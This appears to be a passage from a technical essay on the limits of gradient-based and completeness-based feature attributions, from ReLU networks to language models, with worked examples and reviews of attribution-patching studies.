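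A function can stay very close to a straight line while its slope swings back and forth, so the measurement doesn't establish that crossings in wide networks hardly matter. Between x1 = 0.85 and 1.05, the ripple described above passes through about 500 regions whose slopes differ by 10, yet its deviation is at most 0.0004, far below the 0.015 caused by a single bend in the running example. Low deviation shows that one linear formula describes the whole path well, but not that the exact slope at a point on the path is close to that formula's slope.

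Sotoudeh and Thakur measured large gradient changes between test images and slightly altered versions, which is some evidence that the slope of a single region often isn't the right explanation. But those alterations made the network misclassify the images, so the gradient probably changed more than it would in ordinary directions. Directly comparing slopes in adjacent regions of a modern network, at the distances a user cares about, would answer the question better than any of these studies.

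### Can attributions reveal how a model behaves?

If the exact slope describes too small a neighbourhood, switching to a method that uses inputs further away can make matters worse, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the property described in the previous section, except that the baseline can now be a set of inputs, represented by their average output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

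Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP divides the difference from the baseline among the features by averaging each feature's effect over the possible combinations of other features. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME aren't complete in this sense, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

A second network with two inputs shows how the proof works:

g = −2·ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x2) + 5·ReLU(x1 − 1)

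At (1.5, 0.5), the new network's log-odds are 0.5, the same as the original network's. Both networks output 0 at the baseline (0, 0), and every complete and linear method gives both the attributions (−0.5, 1). But the local slope at (1.5, 0.5) is (3, 2) in the new network and (−3, 2) in the original. Someone who saw only the attributions couldn't tell whether raising x1 would increase or decrease the output.

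Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist. No matter how the model depends on the feature near the input, changing the model further away can produce any attribution. The proof requires the baseline to include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image usually does. It also requires a family of models rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with a simple piecewise-linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this requirement.

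Suppose a user has to decide from an attribution which of two behaviours a model has near the input, such as increasing or decreasing. According to the theorem, the user's worst-case probabilities of deciding correctly for each behaviour add up to at most 1, which the user could also achieve by flipping a coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all.

This is a worst case over all the models in the family, so it doesn't mean that Integrated Gradients misleads on every trained network or that its attributions are false. An attribution of −0.5 correctly describes the effect of changing x1 from 0 to 1.5 in both networks, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a small change.

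Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the functions a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, to show that the failure isn't confined to contrived cases. They state that the attribution and the slope disagree in sign between 25% and 50% of the time when the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. The result needs a further condition, such as a baseline with a mean of zero. If n is 2 and the baseline is the single point 0.866, the stated condition holds, but the signs disagree only about 1% of the time.

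### Where the gradient does better

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast these methods with the plain gradient. They state in Proposition 3.5 that the gradient always shows whether a model responds to changes of less than some distance δ in a feature.

In the proposition as written, δ is fixed before the model, and no single δ works for a family as broad as all piecewise-linear functions. For any δ, a constant function and a function that is flat for a distance of δ/4 around the input and then rises steeply both have zero gradient at the input, but only the second changes within δ. The claim holds if every model in the family has a margin of at least δ along that feature. Fixing δ in advance causes the same problem as fixing h in advance, even though the user now has exact gradients.

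In the running example, suppose a user at (0.95, 0.5) wants to raise the log-odds by changing x1 by up to 0.1. The log-odds average 1.95 over the possible increases and 1.90 over the possible decreases, so raising x1 is better, as expected from its slope of 1. If x1 can change by up to 0.2, the averages are 1.825 and 1.85, so lowering x1 is better, and a user who relied on the slope, which is still 1, would choose the wrong direction.

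Bilodeau and colleagues ran this kind of test on eight tabular and image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks to similar accuracy and computed explanations for 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction raised the output and at identifying which features the model was sensitive to. On simple tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, none of the methods was much better than guessing.

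The image result is the most direct evidence against relying on a single-region slope. A change of 10% of the pixel range is much larger than typical margins, so the slope no longer has to apply. But the experiment doesn't prove that crossing region boundaries caused the failure, because a single pixel has so little influence that the direction of its effect may be hard for any method to predict. The results were similar for changes of 1% to 50%. Below 1%, rounding became a problem, and the output sometimes didn't change.

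They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For the user who can move x1 by up to 0.2, this means trying several values in that range and comparing the outputs. With 20 values per feature, testing each of 784 pixels separately would take 15,680 queries, nearly twice as many as OpenAPI typically used on MNIST. Testing features separately would answer the user's question at the distance that matters, but it wouldn't show how they interact when several change at once.

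### Replies and later impossibility results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that explain themselves through groups of features, objects that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on complicated functions with many linear pieces. Its own theorems show failures in very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes assigning weights to groups of features instead of individual ones, and criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward. That criticism seems a little unfair, since they advise querying the model. The functions needn't be very complicated either, since the pair of two-input networks above needs only one bend in x1 for positive inputs. But groups could help with images, where a user is more likely to care about a collar than about one of its pixels.

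*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different kind of disagreement. It argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The main proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means roughly that equally good models can rank the same features in different orders. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

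Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. A network with slope (1, 2) and another with slope (2, 1) then make identical predictions on every example, but their slopes rank the features in opposite orders. OpenBox would return the correct slope for each. The slope therefore depends on the particular network, and retraining could reverse the ranking without changing any prediction on the data.

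## Does the problem remain in networks that are not piecewise linear, such as language models?

OpenBox and OpenAPI can return exact weights only because a ReLU network uses one linear formula throughout each region. Current language models have no such regions. Their local slope is still well defined, but it changes continuously with the input. A perturbed sample can still fall where the slope is quite different, and a linear explanation then fails in much the same way.

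### Which components curve

Language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or part of one) into a vector called an embedding, then pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The activation functions, attention and normalization in those layers are all curved functions.

GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU. SiLU multiplies z by sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and GELU uses the cumulative Gaussian probability instead of the sigmoid. Both are almost straight once z is a few units from zero, so a network with no other source of curvature would still be close to piecewise linear. SwiGLU, a gated variant, takes two weighted sums a and b of the same vector and outputs SiLU(a)·b. When a is large and positive, the output is nearly a·b, which is curved because it is the product of two linear functions of that vector.

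In attention, each token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens. A softmax computes the weights from the tokens' vectors, so attention also multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. RMSNorm, a common normalization, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. Apart from a fixed rescaling, its outputs all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, which has no flat pieces.

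Recent papers describe language models that use these parts. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters that uses SwiGLU, RMSNorm and attention over a sliding window of 512 tokens. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) gives formulas for DeepSeek-R1 with RMSNorm, softmax attention and SwiGLU. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, lists SwiGLU for Llama 3, GELU for Gemma 3 and Swish (another name for SiLU) for Qwen 3.

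Some newer models use less full attention, but this does not make them piecewise linear. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such hybrids mainstream. For each full-attention layer, Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers and OLMo 3 has three sliding-window layers. Sliding-window layers still use a softmax, though over a limited set of tokens, and Gated DeltaNet still multiplies quantities that each depend on the input.

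### A boundary becomes a bend

To see what replaces the boundary, take the running example and swap its last unit, ReLU(x1 − 1), for a softplus of width w:

w · ln(1 + e^((x1 − 1)/w))

The slope of this unit rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around x1 = 1, mostly within a few multiples of w. The weight of x1 is now 1 − 4·sigmoid((x1 − 1)/w). At (0.95, 0.5), this weight is about 0.97 for w = 0.01 and −0.08 for w = 0.05.

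The value −0.08 is the correct local slope of the softened network, although it looks like the result of a crossing sample. It equals the average slope of the original ReLU network when logistic noise of scale w is added to x1. The gradient of a smooth network therefore already includes some of the blending that SmoothGrad adds.

These are the estimates from a single step of size h along x1:

| h | ReLU | Softplus, w = 0.01 | Softplus, w = 0.05 |
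|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.97 | −0.08 |
| Correct slope | 1 | 0.97 | −0.08 |

When h is much larger than w, the bend acts like a kink. At h = 0.1, all three networks give the same wrong result for w = 0.01 as for a true boundary. When h is much smaller than w, the error falls steadily. The curvature is at most 1/w, so the error is at most h/(2w) by the usual bound for smooth functions. For w = 0.05 and h = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 and the actual error is 0.08.

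Smoothness also removes the worst problem in the ReLU case, where the error stayed the same if the input moved closer to the boundary as h shrank. With w = 0.01, the error is 1.97 at x1 = 0.95 with h = 0.1, 0.49 at x1 = 0.995 with h = 0.01, and 0.05 at x1 = 0.9995 with h = 0.001. In the ReLU network, it is 2 each time. So a perturbation distance fixed in advance can work for every input of a smooth network, if it is well below the width of the narrowest bend but large enough to keep rounding error small.

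GELU and SiLU are smooth, but their bends can still be narrow in the input. Each function has a fixed shape, with a bend a few units wide in the pre-activation z. Measured in the input, this width is divided by ‖∇z‖, so large weights can make the bend arbitrarily sharp.

### The consistency check needs a tolerance

In the softened network, no linear formula holds over any range of x1, so with exact readings OpenAPI's spare equation is almost surely inconsistent with the others at any h.

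The draw that OpenAPI accepted in the ReLU network had offsets (0.04, −0.02), (−0.01, 0.05) and (0.03, 0.03). With w = 0.05, the first two offsets now give weights of about (−0.47, 1.91), while the correct slope is (−0.08, 2). The third reading differs by 0.007 from the value those weights predict. With offsets a tenth as long, the weights are (−0.11, 1.99) and the difference is 0.00006.

The disagreement shrinks with the square of h, but the error in the weights shrinks only in proportion to h. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter therefore reduces the error in the weights only about tenfold, until rounding error dominates. An accepted answer now means that one linear formula fits the samples to within the tolerance, not that the samples share a formula.

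### Attribution patching

Researchers who study the internals of language models routinely use a linear approximation, and they can check it against the measured effect. In activation patching, they run the model on a prompt, replace one component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, and measure how much the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. This extrapolates the local slope over a distance set by the two prompts. In the softened example with w = 0.01, raising x1 from 0.95 to 1.05 lowers the log-odds by 0.1, while extrapolating from the slope gives a rise of 0.097.

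These experiments concern internal activations, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations of inputs.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain that attribution patching is an attractive shortcut because it saves computation. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, and attribution patching estimates all their effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. On Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, it took less computation to find the most important components than any alternative they tried, but it missed some of them for two reasons.

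Saturated attention is one case where gradients give poor estimates in language models. An attention weight of 0.999 changes by only about 0.001 per unit of the score that determines it. If a replacement lowers that score by 8, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.008, but the weight actually falls to about 0.25. As with a sample that crosses a boundary, the slope at the starting point differs from the slope further on. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

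The other is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9 through later layers, overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% makes the total appear to be about zero instead of 0.1. Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by blocking the gradient through each layer in turn and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

Finding the important components requires less accuracy than estimating their effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in the estimated effects on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the measured effects, depending on the combination.

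They then added the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½·δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. One extra backward pass is enough to compute it. They also tried splitting the change into several steps with a correction at each:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
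| Llama-3.1-8B, identifying a recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, identifying a recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The single correction increased the error for Pythia-410M on one task because the change in activation was too large for it. The factual tasks are harder to explain, since Integrated Gradients with ten steps along the path between the two activations still left an error of 64% on Pythia-410M. By completeness, enough steps would give the measured effect exactly. Either the slope changes too abruptly for ten points to capture, or something other than curvature contributes to the mismatch.

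Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the component. The downstream network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). In the running example, the width of one bend determines how far a linear approximation holds, but in a language model the shape of a single GELU is a very poor guide to that distance. Since every layer lies downstream of the input, approximations that start at the input may well hold over shorter distances.

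They also offer a warning sign, the size of the second-order term divided by the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. This ratio serves a similar purpose to OpenAPI's spare equation, but requires access to the model's gradients.

### When the slope is a poor predictor

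*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme failure. It compares predicted and measured effects on 100 prompt pairs in which the model has to work out who receives an object. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, predictions from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching, the method the paper introduces.

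Relevance patching deliberately doesn't use the true gradient. As it works backwards, it treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization and the nonlinear factor in each GELU as constants. So the correct local slope was almost useless for predicting these changes, and a modified slope did very well. (Correlation ignores overall scale, so the predicted sizes could still be off by a common factor.)

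This is consistent with the results of Kramár and colleagues, who tested single neurons and parts of attention heads. Replacing a whole block's output is a bigger change, and a slope is usually less reliable over bigger changes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also report smaller gains for attention outputs.

Attribution patching can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between the two kinds of patching (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For one type of altered instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

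*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign, so a few measurements can correct many estimates. The method measures 256 effects per layer exactly, some of them on a representative sample of components, and shifts every unmeasured estimate by the median error in that sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error. Averages are easier to correct because a component's error tends to have the same sign from prompt to prompt.

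Some linear approximations work better. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) averages the gradient matrix over several examples of a relation, such as a word and its inflected form, and finds that the average approximates GPT-J and Llama-7b well for some relations. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the gradient matrices of individual Gemma-2-2B layers across inputs and finds that a few directions dominate each matrix and that the matrices have very similar profiles. Both results concern internal representations, and a layer that is nearly linear by itself can still be part of a strongly curved network.

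Two other papers bound the error mathematically. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) treats the log-odds of a behaviour as a function of an internal representation and bounds the error of a linear approximation by (L/2) times the squared distance, where L is the largest curvature nearby. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) has a similar theorem for a limited set of activation changes. These bounds give a usable distance only when L is known. In the softened example, L is 1/w, or 100 when w = 0.01. At a distance of 0.1, the bound therefore allows an error of 0.5 in the log-odds, while the actual error is about 0.2.

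### Exact linear maps at one input

Golden claims that, for a given prompt, a linear map of the input embeddings reproduces a language model's output exactly, which sounds like the ReLU case. He writes each component as a factor that depends on the input, multiplied by the input itself. For example, SiLU is sigmoid(z) times z. He then freezes every such factor at its value for the prompt, which leaves a linear network, and differentiates that network to get one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

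The map holds only at a single point. Golden calls the model "pointwise" linear and says that the map isn't accurate near the input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, says that the map will be "extremely different" a short distance away.

For example, a single SiLU unit outputs 0.731 at z = 1. The frozen map, 0.731·z, matches that output exactly, but it underestimates how much the output changes near the input because the unit's true slope there is 0.928. If z rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094, while the true slope gives an increase of 0.093 and the frozen map gives only 0.073.

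Reproducing the output at one input is also a weak test, because infinitely many matrices would pass it. In Llama 3.2 3B each embedding has 3,072 entries, so even for a one-token prompt, each entry of the output gives one equation for 3,072 unknown weights. Golden's matrix deserves attention because it is built from the attention weights and gates that the model used.

Golden contrasts the frozen map with the ordinary gradient, which doesn't reproduce the output when multiplied by the input. The gradient is still correct as a local slope, because even an exact linear formula can have an intercept, which this product omits.

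A user who asks how a language model's answer depends on a word usually wants to know what would happen if it were a different word, and the frozen map has to be computed again for that prompt. This weakens the earlier version's argument that the lack of a neighbourhood matters less for language models because tokens only occupy separate points in the embedding space, although a customer who sends text indeed can't change a word by 0.001.
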